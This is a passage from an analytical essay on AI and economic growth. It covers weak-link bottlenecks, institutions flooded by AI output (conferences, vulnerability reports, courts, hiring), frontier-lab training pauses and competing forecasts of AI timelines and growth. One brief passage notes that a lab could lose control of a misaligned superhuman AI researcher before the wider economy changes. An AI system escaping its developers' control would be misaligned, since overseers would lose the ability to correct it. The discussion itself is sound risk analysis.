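chance of finding a serious error × harm avoided > cost of waiting

In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the American drug regulator, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence of its safety. While she held out, doctors abroad discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. It harmed roughly 10,000 babies worldwide, but very few in America.

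The same formula can count against delay. If a good drug would save 5,000 lives a year, each year of waiting means 5,000 deaths it would have prevented, and hardly anyone will ever know who those people were. The chance of finding an error also depends on someone looking for it, or on evidence arriving from elsewhere. If an application sits unread for six months, the delay does as much harm as a six-month review but brings almost none of the benefit.

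Some frictions mainly protect existing businesses. Most American states require a "certificate of need" before anyone can open certain kinds of health facility. An applicant has to show that the area needs the facility, and rival hospitals can object. The rule was meant to prevent wasteful building, but it also gives hospitals a legal way to delay competitors. From the outside, it looks much like a safety inspection, and the best way to tell the two apart is to check how often the procedure has caught a serious mistake.

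### Weak links as points of attack

The case for resilience is stronger if AI makes deliberate damage easier. Jones argues that the weak links that slow AI's benefits may speed up its harms, because damaging one essential link can have severe consequences. For example, a criminal using AI with superhuman programming skills might hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

The weak-link formula shows how lopsided the effects are. Suppose ten tasks are equally important and the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is 0.5.

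| Change to one task | Change in total output |
|---|---|
| It becomes infinitely productive | +11% |
| Its output halves | −9% |
| Its output falls by 90% | −47% |
| It stops completely | −100% |

Someone can stop the economy by disrupting a single task, but improving it a lot requires work on nearly every task. In May 2021, criminals locked office computers at Colonial Pipeline, whose pipeline carried nearly half of the fuel used on America's East Coast. The company shut the pipeline for several days as a precaution, and many petrol stations ran dry. The losses were still far smaller than the bottom row of the table suggests, because the formula leaves out slack and alternative suppliers. Drivers had fuel in their tanks, and lorries could bring in more.

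Attacks also have weak links. A person who wants to spread a disease has to obtain the germ, grow it and release it, so AI that is very good at designing the germ does little for someone who cannot grow it. Jones's argument is therefore most convincing for attacks that consist entirely of software. Even there, finding a flaw is only the start of an attack. The security company VulnCheck has tracked 442 publicly catalogued software flaws that Anthropic is credited with finding. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that attackers had exploited only two. That is reassuring about the past few months, but victims may discover some attacks much later.

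Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight First Amendment Institute essay recommends resilience as the main defence against catastrophic risks from AI. They want governments to strengthen the systems that an attacker would target, and to reduce uncertainty about what AI is doing. These measures help whether AI progresses quickly or slowly. They think drastic measures to control superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. Restricting powerful models to a few companies could itself create a vulnerability, since a flaw in one model would affect everyone who relied on it.

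Jones's argument helps show where this effort should go, since duplicating a payment system that every shop depends on does more good than duplicating one shop. But resilience works only if enough survives the first failure for people to recover and learn from it. It is a good policy for power cuts and most cyberattacks, but it can't adequately replace prevention where a single failure could be irreversible. It also requires skilled people, who are already struggling to keep up with the problems AI finds.

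### When effort no longer limits demand

Many institutions, such as journals and courts, never limited how many people could use them, because writing a scientific paper or a lawsuit took enough work to keep the number low. AI removes much of the work of writing these documents, but not of reading them.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 papers in each of 2025 and 2026. Its organisers say AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding them. They expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules, and STOC's public list has 1,665. If reading 800 papers took 80% of reviewers' available time, reading 1,665 would take 167%. Submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, rose even more, from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year.

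The organisers responded by adding frictions. Under STOC's call for papers, nobody can be an author on more than five submissions, all papers are public, and reviewers know who wrote them. Authors must also send a 20–30 minute video explaining the work. They may use AI to prepare the slides, but STOC's video instructions require a human author to give the talk and allow reviewers to reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

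The video is a clever choice because it restores work that is easy for someone who understands the paper and hard for someone who doesn't. Watching every video once would take the committee's 99 members about 700 hours in total, or seven hours each, though the instructions do not require them to watch any. Some of the extra papers are probably very good, since AI has been solving open problems. The flood of papers is a failure only if reviewers can no longer find the good ones, and they will not announce their choices until February 2027.

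#### Software flaws

Security researchers face a similar backlog. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its strongest models to find flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that by October the company had found more than 29,000 possible flaws, but people had checked only about 6,000. Anthropic called this checking its bottleneck.

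Its public ledger, which covers open-source software (programs whose code anyone can read and reuse), shows another bottleneck in fixing flaws after they are reported. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the ledger listed 5,276 flaws as of 2 November, excluding duplicates and withdrawn reports. Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed and reported another 4,866 to the people who maintain the software, many of whom are volunteers. VulnCheck notes that Anthropic's total findings had grown by nearly 12,000 since early September, while the number marked as fixed had grown by 15.

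Anthropic has since begun sending unchecked reports to maintainers who ask for them. This clears its own bottleneck by moving the checking to the maintainers. Those who maintain curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of the first 34 reports that they had assessed or published, confirmed six as minor and had not yet decided on nine.

The ledger understates how useful the project is. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that it leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. VulnCheck also counts 442 catalogued flaws, twice the number the ledger marks as fixed. But even if the true number of fixes were several times the ledger's figure, most of the reported flaws would still be unfixed.

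Microsoft has done far better at turning discoveries into fixes. It fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any previous full year, and credits language models for the number discovered (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, 2026). In November it fixed another 1,093, compared with about 100 a month a year earlier (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*, 2026). Microsoft owns the code and can pay engineers to repair it, which most volunteers cannot. The strain now falls on its customers, whose security teams often have to test updates before installing them. They can cope partly by dealing with the most dangerous flaws first. By mid-October, the American government had added only 26 Microsoft flaws that year to its list of flaws that attackers are known to use.

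#### Courts

Studies of courts show that easier access can be valuable even when it creates more work. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined about 2.8 million civil cases in American federal courts. People without lawyers brought 11.3% of cases before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Since then the share has averaged 16.9%, and it reached 22.3% in the last quarter studied, which ended in September 2025. The rise coincided with the spread of AI, but the study does not prove that AI caused it.

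The average number of cases filed in federal courts per quarter rose by only 2.9%, because people with lawyers filed slightly fewer. But a larger share of cases now comes from people without lawyers, and a complaint written by someone without legal training can take a judge longer to understand.

Cohen-Sasson also looked for complaints whose style resembled AI writing. These cited more law than other complaints by people without lawyers, but courts dismissed 61% of them, compared with 54% of the others. AI may have helped people write up weaker cases, or made weak cases look stronger to the people bringing them. But some people who would never have reached a court now get a hearing, and if the success rate stays the same, more people will win. State courts may be changing faster. Excluding debt collection cases, Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in over a third of the civil lawsuits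 filed in 2026 in San Francisco and Santa Clara counties, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*.

#### Job applications

Employers could also learn about applicants from the effort they put into applying. On Freelancer.com, where programmers bid for small jobs, a carefully tailored application used to be a sign that the person would do the work well. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) found that before language models, tailoring an application better by one standard deviation improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, when most bids were between $30 and $250. Once AI could write the applications, this advantage shrank sharply, and well-tailored applications no longer predicted good work.

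Galdin and Silbert then simulated the same market with no written applications. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The total benefit to workers and employers fell by only 1%, partly because nobody had to spend time writing.

Real employers can look for other evidence. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) report that when Freelancer.com gave some workers an AI tool for cover letters, the correlation between tailored letters and employer replies fell by 52%, and employers paid more attention to work histories. This is sensible, but Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and other visible characteristics explain only about 3% of the differences in ability. Relying on work histories also disadvantages beginners, who have none.

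### Cheaper searching and bargaining

AI can make dealing with other people less work for both sides. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist partly because finding suppliers and agreeing contracts is expensive. In *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), Peyman Shahidi, Gili Rusak and colleagues consider what will happen if AI agents do this for people. They expect large savings, along with new problems such as overcrowded markets.

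A simple model of shopping shows both effects. Suppose plumbers' quotes for a job are equally likely to fall anywhere between £200 and £300. A customer who asks for one quote at a time does best by accepting the first one at or below:

lowest price + √(2 × cost of getting a quote × price range)

If each quote costs £8 of the customer's time, the highest quote worth accepting is £240. The customer gets 2.5 quotes on average and pays £220, plus £20 in time. If an AI agent can get a quote for 2p, the limit falls to £202. The customer pays £201 on average, plus £1 for the search, and is £38 better off. But the search takes an average of 50 quotes instead of 2.5, so plumbers have to answer 20 times as many enquiries. If they answer by hand, AI will have flooded another institution with requests. If their own agents can answer, the customer keeps most of the saving.

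Cheaper bargaining could also make agreements possible where people now rely on a ban or a permit. Suppose a hospital would gain £100,000 from night-time helicopter flights, and each of 200 neighbours would accept the noise for £300. Paying them all would cost £60,000, leaving a gain of £40,000. If each agreement costs £250 to negotiate, negotiations would cost £50,000 and the deal would not be worth making. If AI agents can negotiate each agreement for £5, that cost falls to £1,000.

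AI agents would not remove the incentive to bluff. If every neighbour has to agree, the last one to sign can demand most of the £40,000. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a more general limit. When a buyer and a seller each hide what a deal is worth to them, and neither can be sure a worthwhile deal exists, no voluntary procedure can guarantee every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy. AI should therefore help most with deals that fail because they are too much trouble to arrange, and much less with those that fail because someone is holding out for more.

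### Adding friction on purpose

Stock exchanges have long used rules to slow automated trading. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by about 9% in the Flash Crash and recovered most of the loss within minutes. Part of the recovery began after an automatic five-second pause in trading of one important futures contract, which gave buyers time to return. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the new limits that followed the crash, including more circuit breakers (automatic pauses in trading), as an example of how societies can regulate dangerous uses of automation when they appear.

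A badly designed trading pause can worsen a sell-off. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that stopped trading for 15 minutes if shares fell by 5%, and for the rest of the day if they fell by 7%. Because the two limits were so close, traders who feared being unable to sell hurried to do so before the market reached the second one. The rule closed the market early twice in four days, and regulators then suspended the rule.

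AI companies have begun to try pauses of their own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced in November that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The company wanted more time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) from theft and to improve its alignment, or how well it follows intended goals and rules. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

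According to the AI Futures Project's model, the six-week delay to training will make dangerous capabilities arrive only two or three days later. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because the delay is mostly a friction rather than a bottleneck: Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks, so the company will have better methods when training starts.

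*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also promised to try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable. This wait is shorter than the training delay but would have a larger effect, because it would slow AI's contribution to building better AI with every new model. Lifland estimates that observing it throughout a rapid acceleration would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. If the wait were the 60–90 days that Amodei proposes for legislation, the delays would be about two months and 3.5–5 months, respectively. These estimates are uncertain and come from a forecasting model in which AI speeds up its own development.

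The number of days gained also doesn't fully measure the value of a delay. If engineers use the six weeks to fix a security flaw that could have let someone steal the model, the benefit could be enormous even if capabilities arrive on almost the same date. If they find nothing, the company has given up part of its lead for little benefit.

Circuit breakers stop every trader at once, whereas Anthropic's delay leaves its rivals free to continue. Amodei wants legislation that would slow all American developers, but thinks stopping AI development is neither possible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause the research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement, because he thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6–12 months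 ahead of Chinese ones, so a slowdown lasting many years would need China's cooperation.

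## What the positions imply for forecasts of growth and rapid change

Lifland's estimates of a pause's effects concern when AI will be able to do certain work. A forecast of economic growth also depends on how long firms take to adopt that AI and how much adoption raises output. We can call these three parts arrival, spread and gain. Forecasters whose growth figures differ widely often agree about one or two of them.

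Suppose AI becomes able to do all cognitive work, about a third of the economy, at almost no cost. The weak-link formula gives the total gain, which depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The table shows that gain spread over different periods.

| | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total gain in output | 19% | 50% | 238% |
| Extra growth a year if use spreads over 4 years | 4.4% | 10.7% | 36% |
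| Over 8 years | 2.2% | 5.2% | 16% |
| Over 20 years | 0.9% | 2.0% | 6.3% |

People who agree on when AI will master cognitive work can therefore differ fortyfold in their forecasts of what happens next. People can also forecast similar growth for incompatible reasons. For example, two people could both forecast about 5% a year of extra growth, one assuming fast adoption in an economy with tight bottlenecks and the other assuming slow adoption in an economy with looser ones.

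The extra growth also stops once AI has finished spreading. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, compare this kind of technology to the light bulb, which permanently raised output per hour but raised its growth rate only while people were still installing bulbs. For the effect on growth to last longer, AI has to keep prompting new inventions.

A good part of the gap between two forecasts of AI's effect on growth comes from assumptions about how widely AI will be adopted, rather than what it can do. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add about 0.9–1.2% to American GDP over ten years, or up to 1.6% with an investment boom. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses a similar method and gets 20%. It multiplies the share of tasks that AI can do (19.9%) by the productivity gain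 on each (175%) and labour's share of costs (57%). The 175% is much higher than Acemoglu's figure for the gain per task, and comes from projecting forward experiments in which each year of model progress cut the time a task took by 8%. But Acemoglu also assumed that only 23% of the tasks AI could do would be worth automating within ten years. The newer calculation omits this adjustment, which would cut its estimate from 20% to about 4.6%.

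### When AI might replace AI researchers

The AI Futures Project has made the boldest dated forecast of when advanced AI will arrive. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In August, even Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

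The main reason for the change was METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it used to. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. Making staff 1.7 times as productive would speed up progress much less, because progress also depends on chips, and more productive staff do not increase the number of chips.

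They then estimated the arrival date in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in research taste (skill at choosing experiments and learning from them) in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extending the staff's reports of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to simulations that match the 1.7 figure, gives February 2027.

These dates are fairly close together, but they are not independent, because most of the methods rely on METR's estimate or on figures Anthropic published about itself. METR would not have been surprised by an acceleration of only 1.3 times. In that case, AI would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast, and the dates based on 1.7 would be too early.

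*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the full model, which has three stages. AI takes over coding, then catches up with the best researchers in research taste, and then improves itself without human help. The model includes most of the frictions inside an AI company, such as scarcer ideas, slower growth in chips and staff, and the computing power that experiments need. In some simulations, superintelligence follows the superhuman AI researcher within months, while in others the acceleration fades until the company gets more chips.

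The model has no separate limit on training data. It also does not cover the automation of chip factories or the wider economy, so it forecasts only when AI capabilities will arrive. Someone could accept all of its dates and still expect 3% growth in 2030.

The group's dates have also moved a lot. In December 2025 its improved model put fully automated coding at about 2032, several years later than the previous version. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's own estimate for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. As late as August, the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November. It is sensible to revise a forecast after such a surprise, but a forecast that moves this far because of one new estimate could move back just as quickly if that estimate turns out to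 be wrong.

### Why Moll and Imas expect 4–5% growth

Moll and Imas accept that AI's capabilities are exploding, so their disagreement with the boldest forecasters is mostly about how widely AI will spread and how much the economy will gain from it. They recommend first estimating how rich people will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate that implies. Doubling income in 15 years requires growth of 4.7% a year. Growth of 16.6% a year would make people ten times as rich after 15 years and a hundred times as rich after 30. Growth is unlikely to jump overnight. If it stays at 2% for the first five years, doubling income by year 15 requires growth of 6.1% a year for the remaining ten.

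By the same arithmetic, their own baseline requires a large gain from AI. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would make people 35% richer in 15 years, so AI would have to raise output by nearly half on top of that to double their incomes. At σ = 0.5, the economy would gain about that much if all cognitive work became free.

Moll and Imas don't think economic theory rules out double-digit growth, and they point out that a modified textbook model easily produces it. They argue that such models quietly assume five things, all of which would have to hold:

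1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what machines produce, even as it gets cheaper, and spending does not shift to messy jobs, personal services or scarce materials.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy a lot of economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

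If the five conditions were independent and each had a 70% chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would be only 17%. But they are not independent, since AI good enough to automate research would probably automate much else. The fifth may not be necessary. In the simplest model that Trammell and Korinek describe, machines that build more machines can produce 30% growth with no improvement in technology. The list is good evidence that double-digit growth needs many things to go right at once, but weaker evidence that such growth is "extremely unlikely" within 10 to 15 years, as Moll and Imas put it.

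Potlogea and Ho argued in 2025 that people who are almost certain explosive growth will or won't happen are overconfident. The sceptics they criticised give it less than a 1% chance this century, so their criticism does not apply to a forecast that ends around 2040.

Moll has also bet on his view. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he and a partner staked $240,000 against $60,000 from three people, including the philosopher William MacAskill. The three win if, by the end of 2033, American GDP per person rises in a single year to at least 15% above its previous peak.

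At these odds, the bet is worth taking for anyone who puts the chance of explosive growth above 20%, so MacAskill's side need not think it likely. Their threshold may be higher, because the winnings would matter less to them in a much richer world. The bet also tests less than the article claims. Moll would win the bet if growth reached 12% in 2033, even though he and Imas consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in this period.

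### Whether enough people would buy the output

*Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, examines a problem close to the third condition. It argues that large-scale automation would raise the share of output that goes to investment and lower the share that consumers buy. The shrinking consumer market could then deprive AI developers of the returns that pay for innovation.

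Consumption could fall even in a growing economy. Suppose output is 100, of which people consume 80 and firms invest 20. If automation raises output to 150 and firms invest half of it, consumption falls to 75. A company that sells AI tutoring to families then has a smaller market.

A fall in the share of output that people consume could slow an acceleration in growth, but is less likely to cap it, because governments and firms that build machines also buy AI. If that share halved while the economy grew by 30% a year, consumption would return to its old level in less than three years. Developers would still have to be confident enough in that recovery to invest before it happened.

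### Anthropic's scenarios

The clearest three-part forecast is in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, by Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026). They work for or with Anthropic, and Jones did much of the weak-link research. Their model uses a σ of 0.5 and has a separate number for each part of the forecast.

| By 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of workers' tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
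| How often people use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all workers' tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on each | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |

The projected gain depends on the share of tasks AI can affect multiplied by how often it is used for them. Someone who accepts the extreme scenario's assumptions about what AI will be able to do, but expects firms to adopt it only as often as in the modest scenario, should expect about a third of the extreme gain. Korinek and colleagues estimate that at the starting point, in mid-2026, AI could affect 14% of tasks and was used for 10% of those, so it was involved in only 1.4% of workers' tasks.

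The scenarios have no probabilities attached. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* says some economists who reviewed the model saw the extreme scenario as more of a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what was already visible. The extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself, but the model does not show how that would happen. In all three scenarios, faster research adds well under 1% to productivity by 2030. Korinek and colleagues call this a likely lower bound because they left out some of the ways in which research and automation speed each other up. They also left out rapid progress in robotics. The scenarios therefore show what a set of assumptions implies, but they are not evidence against an explosion in research.

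### What economists and AI experts expect

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast growth under different assumptions about AI. In its rapid scenario for 2030, AI can run a business as well as a competent chief executive, and robots can do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance. Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* reports what each group forecast if the scenario happened.

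| Yearly American growth in the rapid scenario | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Median economist | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Median AI expert | 3.7% | 5.3% |

The survey ended in February 2026, so the 14% chance of rapid progress is probably out of date. But raising it to 50% would increase the economists' expected growth in 2030 only from 2.5% to about 2.8%, if their medians are treated as averages. Impressive new models alone will therefore not persuade economists to forecast much faster growth. The institute's statistical analysis likewise found that experts make different long-run forecasts mainly because they disagree about the economic effects of very capable AI, and less because they disagree about how soon it will arrive.

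The economists' figure for the rapid scenario looks too low. It would make the American economy only 25% larger in 2050 than they otherwise expect. Jones and Tonetti's cautious weak-link model gives a 19% gain from free cognitive work alone, without robots. For AI and robots together to add so little over two decades, the economists must expect most of this capability to go unused or other problems to offset it. Many mentioned ageing populations, shortages of energy and chips, and conflict. They were also very unsure, with an 80% range for growth in 2050 of 1% to 7%.

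### What output figures miss

A forecast of slow growth can come true because something went badly wrong. Moll and Imas list cyberattacks among the reasons growth may disappoint, and some of the surveyed economists named war and social collapse. People who hear only the growth figure might find it reassuring.

AI could also become dangerous before it spreads through the economy. Lifland and colleagues believe that no company is on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that China could probably steal the method for training one. A single laboratory could lose control of such a system while hospitals, builders and most law firms still worked much as they do now. GDP would include the laboratory's sales but would not measure the risk it was taking.

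Economic totals can also hide shifts in power. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, the economy in 2030 is almost a third larger than it would have been without AI, but workers' share of income falls from 60% to 45%. These changes nearly cancel out, so workers as a group earn about what they would have earned without AI, and the owners of capital receive nearly all of the gain. Office workers do worst, with pay 11.5% lower than without AI and nearly one in five unemployed. If income brings political influence, that influence would shift towards the owners of capital even if everyone agreed that the growth was a success.

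### How earlier predictions have turned out

The inventor Ray Kurzweil's record shows why the arrival of human-level AI and economic growth need separate forecasts. In about 2000, he predicted human-level AI for the late 2020s, which seemed wild then but is now within the range that serious forecasters give. He also argued that the American economy could safely grow by more than 3.5% a year. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* puts average growth from 2002 to 2024 at only a little over 2%.

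Forecasts of AI's arrival have erred in both directions. In 1988 Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, and later changed this to 2040. More recent technical forecasts look too slow. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published a model with a median date of 2050. Tom Davidson's later model gave 2040, but updating it with recent data moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s, because computing power and algorithms have improved faster than he expected.

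*AI 2027* made enough precise predictions for its authors to grade it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to 75%. Most of the scenario's descriptive predictions were on schedule. They graded their own work, but the error was fairly modest for a scenario that many people dismissed as fantasy. Its hardest predictions, those about 2027, have yet to be tested. The authors have also pointed out that they considered 2027 the most likely year when they published the scenario, but that their median dates were later.

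Predictions about jobs have been less accurate. Radiologists are still in demand ten years after Hinton advised people to stop training them. *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (2026) cites this alongside Amodei's warning in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within five years. It is too early to call that warning wrong, since the five years end in 2030, but Korinek and colleagues describe the labour-market effects so far as relatively muted.

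Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 can be checked much sooner. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to define the prediction precisely enough to test, and put its chance of coming true at about 6%. None of the released models that Hong tested met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, so for the prediction to come true, Anthropic's models would have to improve greatly within a few months.

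Sceptics have so far been right about growth and about the slow reorganisation of work. They deserve only modest credit for the growth forecast, because someone with no insight into AI could have predicted "about 2%" in most recent years and been right. Their predictions about what AI could not do have been less accurate, and Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about forecasting contests may be the next to prove wrong.

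### Measurements that would separate the views

GDP will be one of the last measures to show which position is right. In Anthropic's model, almost all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027. Other measurements should distinguish the scenarios earlier.

| What to measure | Result that favours rapid change | Result that favours slow change |
|---|---|---|
| How much AI speeds up research at a leading laboratory | Well above 1.7 times by the end of 2027, even where chips are short | Still about 1.7 times |
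| Share of workers' tasks done with AI at the start of 2028 | 7% or more | About 2% |
| Total spending on work that AI has made much cheaper | Steady or rising | Falling sharply |
| Time needed to build a power station or data centre | Falls by half | Hardly changes |

The figures for workers' tasks come from the adoption curves in Korinek and colleagues' model. The share rises from 1.4% in mid-2026 to about 2% by the start of 2028 in the modest scenario, 4% in the substantial one and 7.5% in the extreme one. Researchers would have to measure the share the same way each time, because surveys of AI use already differ widely.

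Researchers can test estimates of σ by measuring how spending changes when AI lowers prices. If AI halves the price of some kind of work and σ is 0.3, firms buy about 23% more of it and spend 38% less on it. If σ is 0.75, they spend only 16% less. A result from one industry would not be enough, because demand for software may respond to price very differently from demand for legal advice, but the same pattern across many industries would be good evidence of σ's size.

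Both positions could easily prove partly right. If AI sped up research fourfold by the end of 2027 while its share of ordinary work stayed near 2%, the AI Futures Project would have been right about how soon advanced AI would arrive, and Narayanan and Kapoor would have been right about how slowly it would spread. Economic growth would still look normal, although a few companies would own systems far more capable than anything the rest of the economy was using.
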